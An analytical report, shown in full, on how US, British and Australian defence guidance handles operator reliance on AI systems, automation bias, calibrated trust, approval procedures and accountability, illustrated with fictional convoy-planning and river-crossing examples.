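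In the use stage of its toolkit's first version, the CDAO tells projects to "continue to collect trust and assurance metrics". The use stage of the generative AI version omits this instruction. Projects can still collect these metrics with several tools linked from the toolkit, but most of these tools don't record what operators do.

The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) is a questionnaire from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. According to *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022), until recently researchers could learn about trust only by observing how much people relied on a system. IDA wanted to measure trust itself. Users rate nine statements, four about their understanding of the system (for example, that they understand its limitations) and five about its performance. In tests with civilians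 and people with military ties, TOAST scores predicted scores on related constructs.

That is decent evidence that TOAST measures trust, but a project also needs to know about reliance. Two officers could both give the planner an average of 6 out of 7 even if one opens the patrol report every night and the other never does. An officer who believes she understands the planner's limitations may also be wrong. The older method of watching what people do is better suited to catching bad routes.

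TOAST takes only a few minutes, however, so a brigade could repeat it every month. If ratings of the planner's performance suddenly fell, the engineers would have a reason to look for a fault. The brigade could also compare each officer's rating of her understanding with her results in an exercise, and talk to those who rate themselves highly but do badly.

The toolkit also links to guidance on human-machine teaming, in which people and machines share a task. IDA's *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (2021) defines the term, describes what makes such teams hard to evaluate, and sets out categories of metrics. It notes that these systems had never gone through test and evaluation. The categories can remind evaluators to measure things they might otherwise forget, but evaluators still have to choose the measures and decide what results are good enough.

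Another link leads to a kit for red-teaming human bias. Red teams try to make something fail so that its owners can fix it. The exercise produces behavioral evidence if the red team gives officers plausible but impassable routes and records what they do, but only guesses if the team holds a meeting about the biases officers might have.

| Tool | What it records | Attitude or behavior |
|---|---|---|
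| TOAST | Users' ratings of their understanding and of the system's performance | Attitude |
| IDA's teaming guidance | Nothing directly; it organizes metrics by category | Depends on the metrics chosen |
| Human-bias red-teaming | Whatever the red team decides to try | Behavior, if officers take part in a trial |

Lee (2025) reported a pilot of a measure of responsivity, meaning how well an AI system supports people in a particular task. It tailors its questions to the system and task, whereas questionnaires such as TOAST use the same statements for every system. In one scenario, the participant receives an unverified email that appears to come from the company's IT team. Scores were higher where the researchers had designed for high responsivity. The pilot also found signs of copy-pasted responses, and the researchers were still studying how the measure relates to behavior.

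Another approach is to disrupt a simulated task and measure how people and machines behave before, during and after the disruption. The brigade could cut off the planner's patrol reports halfway through an exercise and see how long officers take to notice. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes these methods as promising but calls for more research to develop and validate them.

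### Counting what operators accept

A brigade can measure reliance without a perfect instrument by counting how often officers accept right and wrong recommendations. Suppose it replays 200 past convoys in an exercise, using records of which roads were passable. The planner's recommendation is right in 160 cases and wrong in 40. One officer accepts 150 of the right recommendations and 28 of the wrong ones, while a warier colleague accepts 130 and 15.

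The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations an officer accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right ones she rejects. Joint accuracy is the share of cases in which the officer and the planner together reach the right answer. The last column adds an officer who accepts every recommendation.

| | First officer | Warier officer | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 28 of 40 (70%) | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |
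| Under-reliance | 10 of 160 (6.25%) | 30 of 160 (18.75%) | 0 of 160 (0%) |
| Right answers | 150 + 12 = 162 | 130 + 25 = 155 | 160 + 0 = 160 |
| Joint accuracy | 81% | 77.5% | 80% |

The calculation assumes that overriding a wrong recommendation always yields the right answer and overriding a right one always yields a wrong answer. This is true when there are two roads and exactly one is passable. With more roads, an officer may reject one bad road and pick another bad one. If that happened half the time, joint accuracy would fall to 78 percent for the first officer and about 71 percent for the warier one. An officer who rejects a good road may also find a second good one.

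The first officer has the highest joint accuracy, though it is only one percentage point above the planner's alone. The warier officer's joint accuracy is lower than the planner's alone, but she is better at telling good advice from bad. Her acceptance rate is about 44 percentage points higher for right recommendations than for wrong ones, compared with about 24 points for the first officer. She needs more convincing before she accepts any recommendation, and because four in five are right, she loses more correct answers through caution than she gains.

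Joint accuracy also treats sending a convoy down a mined road and sending it on a needless detour as equally bad. The first officer accepts 13 more wrong routes than her colleague, who rejects 20 more right ones. If a mined road is more than about 1.5 times as bad as a detour (20 ÷ 13), the warier officer is the better one. In a war zone the ratio is presumably far higher. Someone has to set this ratio before the exercise, because it determines which officer passes.

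The planner's records can't replace such an exercise. They would show that the first officer accepts 89 percent of recommendations and her colleague 72.5 percent, but not which of those recommendations were right. If a convoy gets stuck, the officers learn that the recommendation was bad. Under-reliance is almost impossible to see in daily use, because no truck takes the road an officer rejects, so there is usually no evidence that the recommendation was right.

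Like the test of competence, the exercise needs plenty of errors. If the officer accepts 28 of 40 errors, the officer's long-run acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 82 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). With 7 of 10, the range would be 40 to 89 percent. A brigade that can't find 40 real errors can plant some, spread among ordinary cases so that officers don't become unusually alert.

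Accepting a recommendation also doesn't prove that it influenced the officer, who might have chosen the northern road anyway. To find out, the brigade can ask for her choice before showing her the planner's, then count how often she switches. This takes longer, but it distinguishes officers who defer to the planner from those who already agreed with it.

A project could turn these counts into a standard by requiring, for example, that officers accept no more than 20 percent of wrong routes and reject no more than 15 percent of right ones. It would need both limits, because an officer could meet the first by rejecting every route and the second by accepting every route.

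### Experiments on explanations, warnings and training

In its question about automation bias, the CDAO gives training and system design as the remedies. Design changes usually involve adding explanations or warnings, and both have had mixed results in experiments.

Explaining why an automated aid makes mistakes can lead people to rely on it too much. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), university students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with the help of an automated aid. Students who saw the aid make mistakes distrusted it, even when it was reliable. Telling them why it might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, including when that reliance wasn't warranted. An officer who learns that old maps cause bad routes might react the same way, feeling that she can now manage the problem.

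An explanation helps when it makes the AI's answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five studies with 731 participants, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. In hard mazes, people who saw the AI's proposed path highlighted were less likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. Following the path to see whether it ran into a wall took much less effort than solving the maze. In easier mazes, where people could check the answer without help, the explanation made little difference. The convoy equivalent would be a map with each patrol report pinned to the recommended road, rather than a paragraph explaining why that road was recommended.

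Another method is to make people think before they agree. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 online participants to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's advice. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to get it. Together, these "cognitive forcing" designs reduced over-reliance compared with displaying an explanation or the AI's confidence, but didn't eliminate it. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a project that measures success by adoption or trust questionnaires could end up removing the designs that work best against over-reliance.

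The wording of a warning also matters. For *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with responses from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in the paper's title, participants agreed with it less and got more answers right. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. This complicates the toolkit's item on human-like features, because a team might remove "I'm not sure" for sounding too human. Removing "I have checked these figures" and keeping "I'm not sure" would make more sense than a general ban on the first person.

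The evidence on training is less encouraging. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed about 20 hours of AI literacy training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it didn't fully protect the doctors from the errors. It was also much longer than the one-hour courses that a busy brigade might choose.

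A little knowledge of AI may make people more likely to over-rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military-style task, identifying aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. Participants answered first and could change their answers after receiving the advice. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with somewhat more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among those who knew the most. The study measured participants' knowledge rather than assigning it, so other differences between the groups may explain the results. If the pattern holds for training, a short introductory course could lead an officer who was sensibly wary of AI to trust it too much.

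None of these experiments tested military staff doing their own jobs. Officers have more at stake than people solving mazes online and may check more carefully, but they may also be more tired and have less time. The results justify trying a design that makes checking quick, or one in which the officer chooses first, but not assuming that either will work. The brigade can test either design by repeating its 200-convoy exercise with and without it.

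### Calibrated trust in the Department's test guidance

The February 2025 test guidebook, which is for government test teams, is more explicit about measurement than the toolkit. In its summary of the CDAO's advice on testing people and systems together, the Department of Defense tells testers to "measure warfighter trust across operational conditions" and to evaluate how well that trust is calibrated to the system's performance. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how well the system works. If the planner is right 95 percent of the time on main roads and 60 percent of the time on mountain roads in snow, an officer who accepts 90 percent of its routes in both places has poorly calibrated trust.

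This is much easier to see from her acceptances than from a questionnaire. Suppose that when it snows, the planner's accuracy falls from 95 to 60 percent and her average rating of it falls from 6 to 5 out of 7. Nobody can say whether her rating fell by the right amount, because the two scales have no common unit. The methods the CDAO lists for testers across the whole subject include behavioral tests as well as surveys and interviews, but a test team that chose only surveys would have this problem. The guidebook's summary sets no figure for acceptable calibration.

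Other parts of the advice would improve almost any test of reliance. Testers should find out whether warfighters know the system's limits and can predict its behavior, and should measure their situational awareness with more than self-reports. Tests should include spikes in workload, when an officer is most likely to accept a route without reading it. Testers should also assess training on representative warfighters rather than engineers, contractors or "golden" crews, the handpicked teams that make a system look good. For explainable AI, they should measure how explanations affect decisions and mission performance, though the CDAO acknowledges that there is no off-the-shelf way to do this.

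Practice seems to lag behind the guidance. Seven months after the guidebook's date, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) observed in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testing had concentrated on the performance and reliability of the technical artifact. They argued that how people integrate the artifact into their work had received less attention, although it may affect performance. A project team using the toolkit could start to correct this by asking its testers for separate acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations, along with the planner's accuracy.

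## What the documents ask about the human decision

An officer may judge an AI system's output well and still have little influence on the decision because she lacks the time or authority to reject that output. The toolkit covers this mainly in item 2.5.3, the only gate in the generative AI version that is entirely about the human role. In the first version, the Department of Defense worded it as "What degree of human involvement is needed for the system once deployed?" The project must also say whether it has a procedure for when the system's automated decisions or activities require human approval, and whether it has clearly defined the responsibilities of the system and the human, including any overlap.

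The item comes up during ideation, so a team that wants an officer to approve every output can still design the screen around that approval. The mention of overlap is also useful because, if the software and the officer must both check a route for minefields, she may skip her check, assuming the software has done it.

The project team supplies all the answers. The toolkit offers no scale of human involvement, such as one from approving every output to reviewing a weekly sample. It also has no default for a team that can't decide, and no test of whether the chosen degree of involvement is adequate. A team could answer "low" to the main question and "yes" to the other two. The Department of Defense describes its responsible-AI work as translating principles into "concrete benchmarks for each use case", but a team can complete this gate without writing a benchmark.

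### Judgment, accountability and the off switch

The toolkit also uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which appears in the Department's policy on autonomous weapons, and says the appropriate level depends on context. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says the phrase has no formal or agreed definition. In 2016 the US Mission to the United Nations described the phrase as deliberately vague, because the right level changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. Just Security also mentions the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail. A team could use these factors as headings and write down what each one requires of the officer, or it could write only that its system allows appropriate judgment.

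Item 2.5.4 covers responsibility flows, meaning who does each task, who checks it and who answers for it. The Department of Defense refers teams to its Responsibility Flows Questionnaire, which has only one question on accountability flows for commanders and operators. A team could answer it with "Operators answer to their commander", which is true of any military unit, whether or not it uses AI. A more useful answer would trace one error through the unit, for example when the software misstates a report, an officer approves the draft and the commander acts on it. The team would write down who could have stopped the error at each step and who answers for it.

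Teams must also explain how responsibilities change from stage to stage. This matters to operators because the engineers who know a model's faults may have moved to another project by the time a brigade uses it. Item 2.5.5, on oversight, mostly concerns managers. It covers executive dashboards, vendor oversight plans and program reviews, which may not show whether officers read what they approve.

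A team needs a plan or an interface to verify individual outputs. An interface with source links lets people check them, but only a plan can require a particular officer to do so before the commander's briefing.

For the use stage, the Department of Defense wants procedures for disengaging, deactivating or rolling back a system that shows unintended behavior. The item doesn't specify who may use them. If ten brigades share a language model, a staff officer could stop using it for the night, a commander could suspend it in one brigade, and only a central office could switch it off for everyone. If the procedures cover only the central shutdown, the staff officer won't know whether she may go back to paper maps.

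The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system their personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement does not specify who in the government decides.

Item 2.4.3 concerns the burdens a system places on people, such as cognitive load, dilemmas and moral injuries. When the US Department of Defense later reworded the item for the web application, it dropped moral injuries but kept the other two, and changed the heading from reducing "Ethical/Risk Burdens" to reducing risk.

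The omission matters because the way a team arranges a decision can cause moral injury. An officer who must approve drafts she has no time to check takes the blame for decisions she does not control. If she approves an attack because of a report the model invented, and civilians die, she may live with the guilt for years. Cognitive load is easier to measure because a team can watch officers during an exercise, while moral injury may not appear until months after an operation. Reducing cognitive load can also make the decision worse if a shorter draft leaves out a disagreement between two reports that would have made her hesitate.

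### A language model that drafts courses of action

Suppose a brigade has to take a town on the far side of a river by dawn. Its staff normally writes several courses of action, which are different ways to carry out the mission, and compares them, and the commander chooses one. The brigade now has a language model that reads the orders and reports and drafts three courses of action. The project team might have settled the gate with this fictional answer:

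> Human involvement is high. The system only drafts courses of action. A staff officer checks and approves each draft before it goes to the commander, who makes the final decision. The system and the staff both look for risks.

This meets the wording of the gate. It gives a degree of involvement, a point at which a human must approve, a division of responsibility and an overlap. But the brigade must still work out most of the decision for itself, including the time for review.

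Before the software arrived, six officers took five hours to write three courses of action, and they checked much of the material as they wrote. The software drafts them in ten minutes. If the drafts contain 150 factual statements and each takes two minutes to check, six officers can check them all in 50 minutes. The brigade then saves four hours, provided somebody reserves the six officers for checking. But a commander who hears that drafting takes ten minutes may schedule the briefing in half an hour and send five of the officers to other work. The remaining officer has 20 minutes, enough to check ten of the 150 statements. She can still approve the drafts, so the project's answer remains true.

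Even with more time, the officer could miss an option that all three drafts leave out. Suppose they all cross the river at the same bridge because the model didn't use a report of a shallow crossing upstream. The officer could verify every sentence without learning about that crossing. The commander would still make the final decision, as the team promised, but only among options the software selected. An approval procedure applies to what a system has produced, so it gives little protection against omissions. To notice the gap, the officer would have to see the unused reports or sketch her own course of action before opening the drafts.

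Sources may also conflict. For example, a drone photograph from an hour ago might show the bridge standing, while yesterday's engineering report rates it too weak for tanks. Both could be correct. The model writes that the bridge is usable and cites the photograph because it is newer. An officer who follows the link sees the bridge standing, which seems to confirm the sentence. The team's answer doesn't require the draft to show the older report or require anyone to call the engineers.

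If the bridge collapses under the first tank, investigators will want to know what the officer saw. If the record shows only her name and the time of approval, they can't tell from it whether she checked the bridge. They also can't reliably recreate the draft by entering the same prompt again.

They will also want to know who is accountable for the error. The officer approved the draft and the commander chose it, but the project team may have known from testing that the model favors recent sources. The team answered that "the staff" is responsible for checking, which could mean the officer with 20 minutes or whoever sent her colleagues away. The White House memorandum keeps commanders responsible "at every level of command", but that sentence concerns obligations such as protecting civil liberties and avoiding unlawful surveillance. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' introduction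 to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, the memorandum places accountability for AI use in the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. The commander would therefore probably be accountable for the operation, but it would still be unclear who had to warn the commander about the model's bias toward recent sources.

The project team could close these gaps with a few rules. Those in the table are fictional, and another brigade might choose different ones.

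| Left undecided | A rule that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Time for review | Six officers get 50 minutes. If they have less, they check the statements on which the plan depends and tell the commander what they skipped. |
| Evidence the officer must see | The source of each such statement, and a list of the reports that the model didn't use |
| Conflicting sources | The draft shows both. An officer calls the unit that wrote the older report, and the commander hears about any conflict that remains. |
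| What the brigade records | The prompt, reports, draft and model version, with the officer's checks and changes |
| Who answers for an accepted error | The officer for the checks assigned to her, the commander for the choice and the time allowed, and the program manager for known faults that the team didn't report |

These rules fit on half a page. The project team could not write them alone, because it doesn't know how many officers the brigade can spare at night. It could write them with the brigade during ideation, but the gate doesn't require this.

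### How Directive 3000.09 treats the same decision

The Department of Defense has firmer rules for weapons. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This wording is as open-ended as the toolkit's, but the directive adds requirements that the gate lacks.

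By default, the directive requires a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended to end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The gate has a team define the division of work between human and machine somewhere in its documents, whereas the directive requires the interface itself to be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by clearly showing which actions they perform and which the system performs. The interface must also give operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. The military departments must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment, although the directive sets no pass mark.

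Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third reviewer is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. At the second review, they verify that the interfaces, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment. They have no agreed measure of appropriate judgment either, but they are named officials who can refuse approval. The directive's flow chart has a box for refusal that reads "Do not develop or field the system."

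The reviewers also verify that the project has plans for following the Department of Defense's AI ethical principles and responsible-AI strategy. The Department suggests using the toolkit to demonstrate this, and was developing a package of supporting documents for these reviews when the first version came out. An answer to gate 2.5.3 could therefore be reviewed by three officials who can reject it, while for most other systems the project team may be the only judge.

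The directive is under revision. The presidential memorandum, dated June 5, 2026, ordered the Department to update it within 90 days and review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the update was due in early September. As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the Department has issued it, and the 2023 text is the latest confirmed version.

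### Why the drafting software may escape senior review

Under the 2023 text, the brigade's software would probably get no senior review, because the directive doesn't apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". The software writes plans for a staff to read and doesn't fire weapons. The table compares the software with two other systems that a brigade might use.

| What the system does | Whether the directive applies | Whether it needs senior review |
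|---|---|---|
| Drafts courses of action for the staff | Probably not | No |
| Finds and ranks targets for a weapon, and an operator selects each one | Yes, as part of a semi-autonomous weapon system | No |
| Selects and engages targets without further operator input | Yes, as an autonomous weapon system | Yes, unless an exemption, an earlier approval or a waiver covers it |

The second system still has to meet the directive's rules on testing, interfaces and operator training. It is exempt from senior review because the operator keeps control over the selection of targets. An operator who approves forty suggested targets an hour without looking at them still formally makes each selection, so the system stays exempt even though the quality of her decisions is what a reviewer would most need to examine. The Department of Defense does want programs to document why they are exempt, before development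 and again before fielding, so an auditor would have a record to review.

The amount of human control can also depend more on procedure than on engineering. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission on their own. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision on each target. A brigade could similarly loosen its approval rule for drafts without changing any code. For weapons, the directive makes combatant commanders responsible for preventing unapproved uses that go beyond an exemption. The drafting software has no such safeguard unless the project or the brigade creates one.

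The software may fall under the directive. Just Security finds it unclear where the Department's definitions or policy place AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. A model that recommends crossing at a bridge is far from that description, but one that lists which enemy positions to shell first is closer, and the same product could draft both recommendations.

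Calling all such software a weapon system would have drawbacks. Three of the Department's most senior officials can't review every program that helps a staff write plans, and a label that covered the software in the river crossing example might also cover a program that schedules fuel deliveries. A narrower change would extend the directive's rules on interfaces and operator training to software that recommends the use of force, and keep senior review for autonomous weapons.

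A further difficulty is that circumstances can change after a commander approves a strike or a plan. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one, or whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful strike. The river crossing raises a simpler version of the problem. If the commander chooses a course of action at midnight and the river floods at three, someone must know whether the midnight decision still stands. Neither of the gate's sub-questions covers how long an approval lasts.

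Senior review also has weaknesses. The Deputy Secretary can waive it for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic urged the Department to limit these waivers and make the reviews transparent. Without some transparency, outsiders can't tell what level of judgment the reviewers accepted as appropriate, and other projects can't learn from their decisions.

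### Whether the question should stay open

The best argument for open wording is that the right degree of human involvement varies widely between uses. An officer may need to check a program that transcribes radio messages only when she doubts a word, while a plan for an attack needs much more of her attention. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles may have only seconds to respond. The directive allows for this by exempting some operator-supervised defensive systems from senior review if they engage objects rather than people.

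Commanders also need discretion. A rule reserving 50 minutes for review would be dangerous if the enemy were 30 minutes away, which the commander on the spot would know and whoever wrote the form would not. If commanders answer for the operation, they have a fair claim to decide how their staffs prepare it.

However, the gate's question sets no criteria for an approval procedure. A team without one would have to answer "no" to a sub-question, but any procedure passes, including one that gives an officer 20 minutes to check 150 statements. The written answer may even do some harm. The Department of Defense promotes the toolkit's documentation as a way to demonstrate due diligence quickly if a project comes under scrutiny. After the bridge collapsed, a project could use its answer to show that it had considered the human role, even though the answer had not helped the officer.

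Another weakness in the argument from discretion is that the open wording gives the choice to the program manager rather than the commander. The project team answers the gate question during ideation, perhaps two years before a particular commander sees the system. The program manager's decisions about the screen, the sources and the records then limit what the commander can do. For example, a commander can't order the staff to read the reports that the model didn't use if the software doesn't list them.

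The Department of Defense seems to have wanted something firmer than open questions, since its 2023 directive instructs the CDAO to work with the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering on "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the ethical principles. A requirement for this gate could be testable without fixing the degree of involvement. The team could give its answer to two staff officers from outside the project, describe the conflict over the bridge, and ask each what she must do next and whom she must tell. If they disagree or don't know, the team hasn't settled the gate. The test would take about an hour, and the team's answer for the river crossing would fail it.

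Firm rules can also give commanders discretion. The directive requires senior review but lets the Deputy Secretary waive it in an emergency. The gate could work the same way. The project would set defaults for time, evidence, conflicts, records and responsibility, and the commander could change any of them by recording the reason. If the enemy were 30 minutes away, the commander could cut the review to ten minutes, and the officer would know which statements to check first.

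## What British and Australian defence guidance asks about operators

The gaps in the American documents may be due to their breadth. Guidance on responsible AI has to cover everything from payroll software to missiles, and perhaps no document that broad can set a standard for operators. Britain and Australia have written guidance of the same general kind, which provides a limited test of this explanation. The test is limited because allied officials read one another's work and may have overlooked the same things.

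### Britain's directive

Britain's main document is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. In Part 1, the directive, "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks good practice that staff apply as far as they can. This version dates from November 2024, but the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency were already implementing the policy that May, according to the Ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). The Ministry promised to review the document at least every two years, and no replacement appears to be public as of early December 2026.

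All Ministry staff must apply the directive, and end users are among the groups it names specifically. Its examples of the AI it covers include logistics planning and software that develops courses of action, so it would apply to both the convoy planner and the model that drafted the river crossing plan. It doesn't cover common office tools when their output carries little risk, but users are still responsible for checking that output.

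The firmest rule on competence is the UK Ministry of Defence's requirement that all staff receive appropriate training and supervision until they are sufficiently competent. A British staff officer new to the convoy planner would therefore need supervision, whereas the American toolkit has no rule about untrained users. But the British directive doesn't define "sufficient", and the Ministry acknowledged that it had no set competency profiles for any AI-specific role. It recommends, but does not require, analyzing what competence each role needs.

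Several people are responsible for staff competence. Leaders at every level have to ensure that their staff stay competent, and a nominated person in each major organization has to ensure that everyone working with AI is suitably qualified and experienced. AI Knowledge Tree's *Principles into Practice*, one of a set of online cards made with help from the Ministry's research laboratory, describes this as a mandate. That is roughly right, although the only "must" in the paragraph setting out these duties is about consulting another official. If the convoy officer did not understand the planner, her commander and the nominated person could each blame the other.

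The directive covers reliance in more depth than the American toolkit does. The Ministry wants training to help users "calibrate their trust" in a system under different conditions, as does the Pentagon's test guidebook. The directive also calls it essential for training to include unusual cases that strain the human-machine team and force people back to older ways of working. For example, the convoy officer might practice for a night when the planner fails and she has only paper maps and a radio. However, "essential" is not one of the directive's two defined terms, and the paragraph on analyzing users' training needs uses "should".

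Another recommendation is that when AI advises an operator, the project should identify her other sources of information, to learn how much the AI may influence her decision. The convoy team might list patrol reports, weather forecasts and calls to the military police. If the officer can get none of these after midnight, the AI planner is effectively choosing the route. This exercise wouldn't reveal whether an officer who has the patrol reports reads them.

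Several rules on human-AI teams are compulsory. Projects must identify their users and involve them in developing and testing the system, including tests after an update or retraining. They must also write human-factors requirements with acceptance criteria that state when the design passes. These criteria could set a pass mark for operators, such as "Officers notice nine out of ten impassable routes", but criteria for the screen, such as "An officer can find the map's date within five seconds", would also satisfy the rule.

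The British directive requires projects to state where people are involved and who is ultimately accountable in each agreed context of use, and to re-examine human control when the context changes. If a British brigade began using its convoy planner to route ambulances, for example, the project would have to re-examine the officer's role. The American gate on human involvement applies at the ideation stage and does not require another review when the context changes. The directive's standard of "context-appropriate" human involvement is as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment".

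In one of the directive's examples, AI takes over route planning from people, and the Ministry suggests arguing that the risk of failure is no greater than when humans planned the routes. Suppose officers alone choose a passable road 80 times out of 100, the planner alone 85 times, and officers using the planner 78 times because they override it at the wrong moments. Comparing the planner alone with the officers alone would favor the planner, even though the convoys had become less safe.

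### Who enforces the directive

Each of the Ministry's major organizations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its executive board must send an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, with auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the Ministry's top civil servants. By October 2025, 17 organizations had nominated these officers, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The officers oversee governance and training, but they don't test or certify systems and aren't responsible for deploying them in operations. An organization could truthfully report that it has a training process even if nobody has checked whether its convoy officers can spot a bad route.

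Projects also need approval at a level that depends on their ethical risk. Those with the two highest ratings go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers, while those with the two lowest stay within the organization. The rating is for residual risk, the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. The officer's check can count as one of these safeguards. If the convoy planner's risk is "severe" without her check and "moderate" with it, the project avoids senior approval on the assumption that she catches the errors.

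If a system in operation behaves outside acceptable bounds, the Ministry must withdraw it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. This sanction is stronger than any in the American toolkit, but it can be applied only if someone notices the behavior.

The directive's cover note says the directive is in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state", and tells organizations that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. In its 2025 report, which summarizes organizations' own statements, the UK Ministry of Defence said implementation was at a "formative stage". More than half of the organizations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, but the report gives no figures on operators' competence. The most significant challenge in all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. This shortage also weakens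 the supervision rule, because a brigade without an experienced user has nobody to supervise a new one.

Part 2 of JSP 936, an ethical risk assessment toolkit, is listed as unavailable to the general public in AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*. The toolkit includes a five-question primer that teams can use as a starting point, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *The UK's AI Principles*. The Defence AI Centre has also published an AI Practitioner's Handbook, which is organized around the system's lifecycle, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Either document may contain more about operators than the directive does, but the Ministry presents Part 2 as help with complying, so any pass mark in Part 2 would probably be advisory.

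Adoption is a priority in Britain as well. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to all staff from the defence secretary and senior leaders, called for a cultural shift away from "scepticism and occasional use of AI". Six months earlier, the Ministry's ethics advisory panel had discussed proposals for an updated policy document. The Ministry's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) record a comment that the proposals lacked a focus on trust and that such documents should now explain AI products' limitations as well as their benefits.

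Calibrated trust sometimes requires scepticism, for example when the convoy planner is working from old maps. The letter promises an updated skills framework, revised military education, and AI in every major exercise, with a structured way to capture lessons. Those exercises would be a good place to plant bad routes and count how often officers accept them.

### Australia's 2021 method

Australia's first document, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan et al., 2020), describes the results of a 2019 workshop in Canberra attended by 104 people from 45 organizations. The Australian Department of Defence (2021) released the report in February 2021 to improve communication between software engineers, integrators and operators. It does not represent an official position.

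Participants used an online platform to propose 84 hypotheses about ethical AI, attach evidence and vote on them. The organizers developed 20 topics from the best-supported hypotheses and further advice from defense officials. By a rough count, seven of these topics are largely about the people who use or command AI systems: education, command, transparency, human factors, scope, confidence and the authority pathway (how AI might support tactical decisions).

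The discussion of reliance is better than anything in the American toolkit. It covers automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance. It explains that over-reliance can develop when people see a new system working reliably and don't learn its limits, which leaves them unprepared when it fails in a different setting. The participants also wondered what a commander should make of a 65 percent confidence figure from an AI, and whether it would help without knowledge of the system's limitations.

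The report also describes a case in which people failed to act on correct output. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. The ship's computer readouts showed a civilian transponder signal, but several crew members remembered the aircraft being identified as an F-14, and some reported that it was descending when it was climbing. Devitt and colleagues suggest that software presenting the evidence for each explanation might have helped the commander, provided it did so clearly in the time available. But the crew already had a correct readout, so better software would have helped only if the officers were ready to believe it.

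The paper uses the existing term "moral crumple zone" for when an operator takes the blame for a failure of the wider system. The officer who had 20 minutes to check 150 statements was in this position. Participants wanted legal and ethical frameworks prepared in advance so that individuals would not bear a disproportionate share of the penalty.

The three tools at the end of the report omit much of this detail. Only one of the checklist's six items, item C, mentions operators. It has the team explain how the AI "integrates with human operators" to ensure effectiveness and ethical decisions. A footnote refers to the sections on governance and trust, which cover automation bias and over-reliance, but a hurried team could skip them and answer, "The planner recommends a route and the officer approves it," without addressing either problem.

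The risk matrix has columns for the activity, ethical issue, risk, actions, timeline, outcome, responsible party and status. The convoy team could enter "officers approve impassable routes" as the risk, an exercise with planted errors as the action, a deadline, and a major as the responsible party. This would be a decent plan, but the matrix doesn't require the team to enter any risk about operators, and its worked example is about bias in an algorithm. Also, the risk column is for risks to the project's objectives, which aren't the same as risks to the truck drivers.

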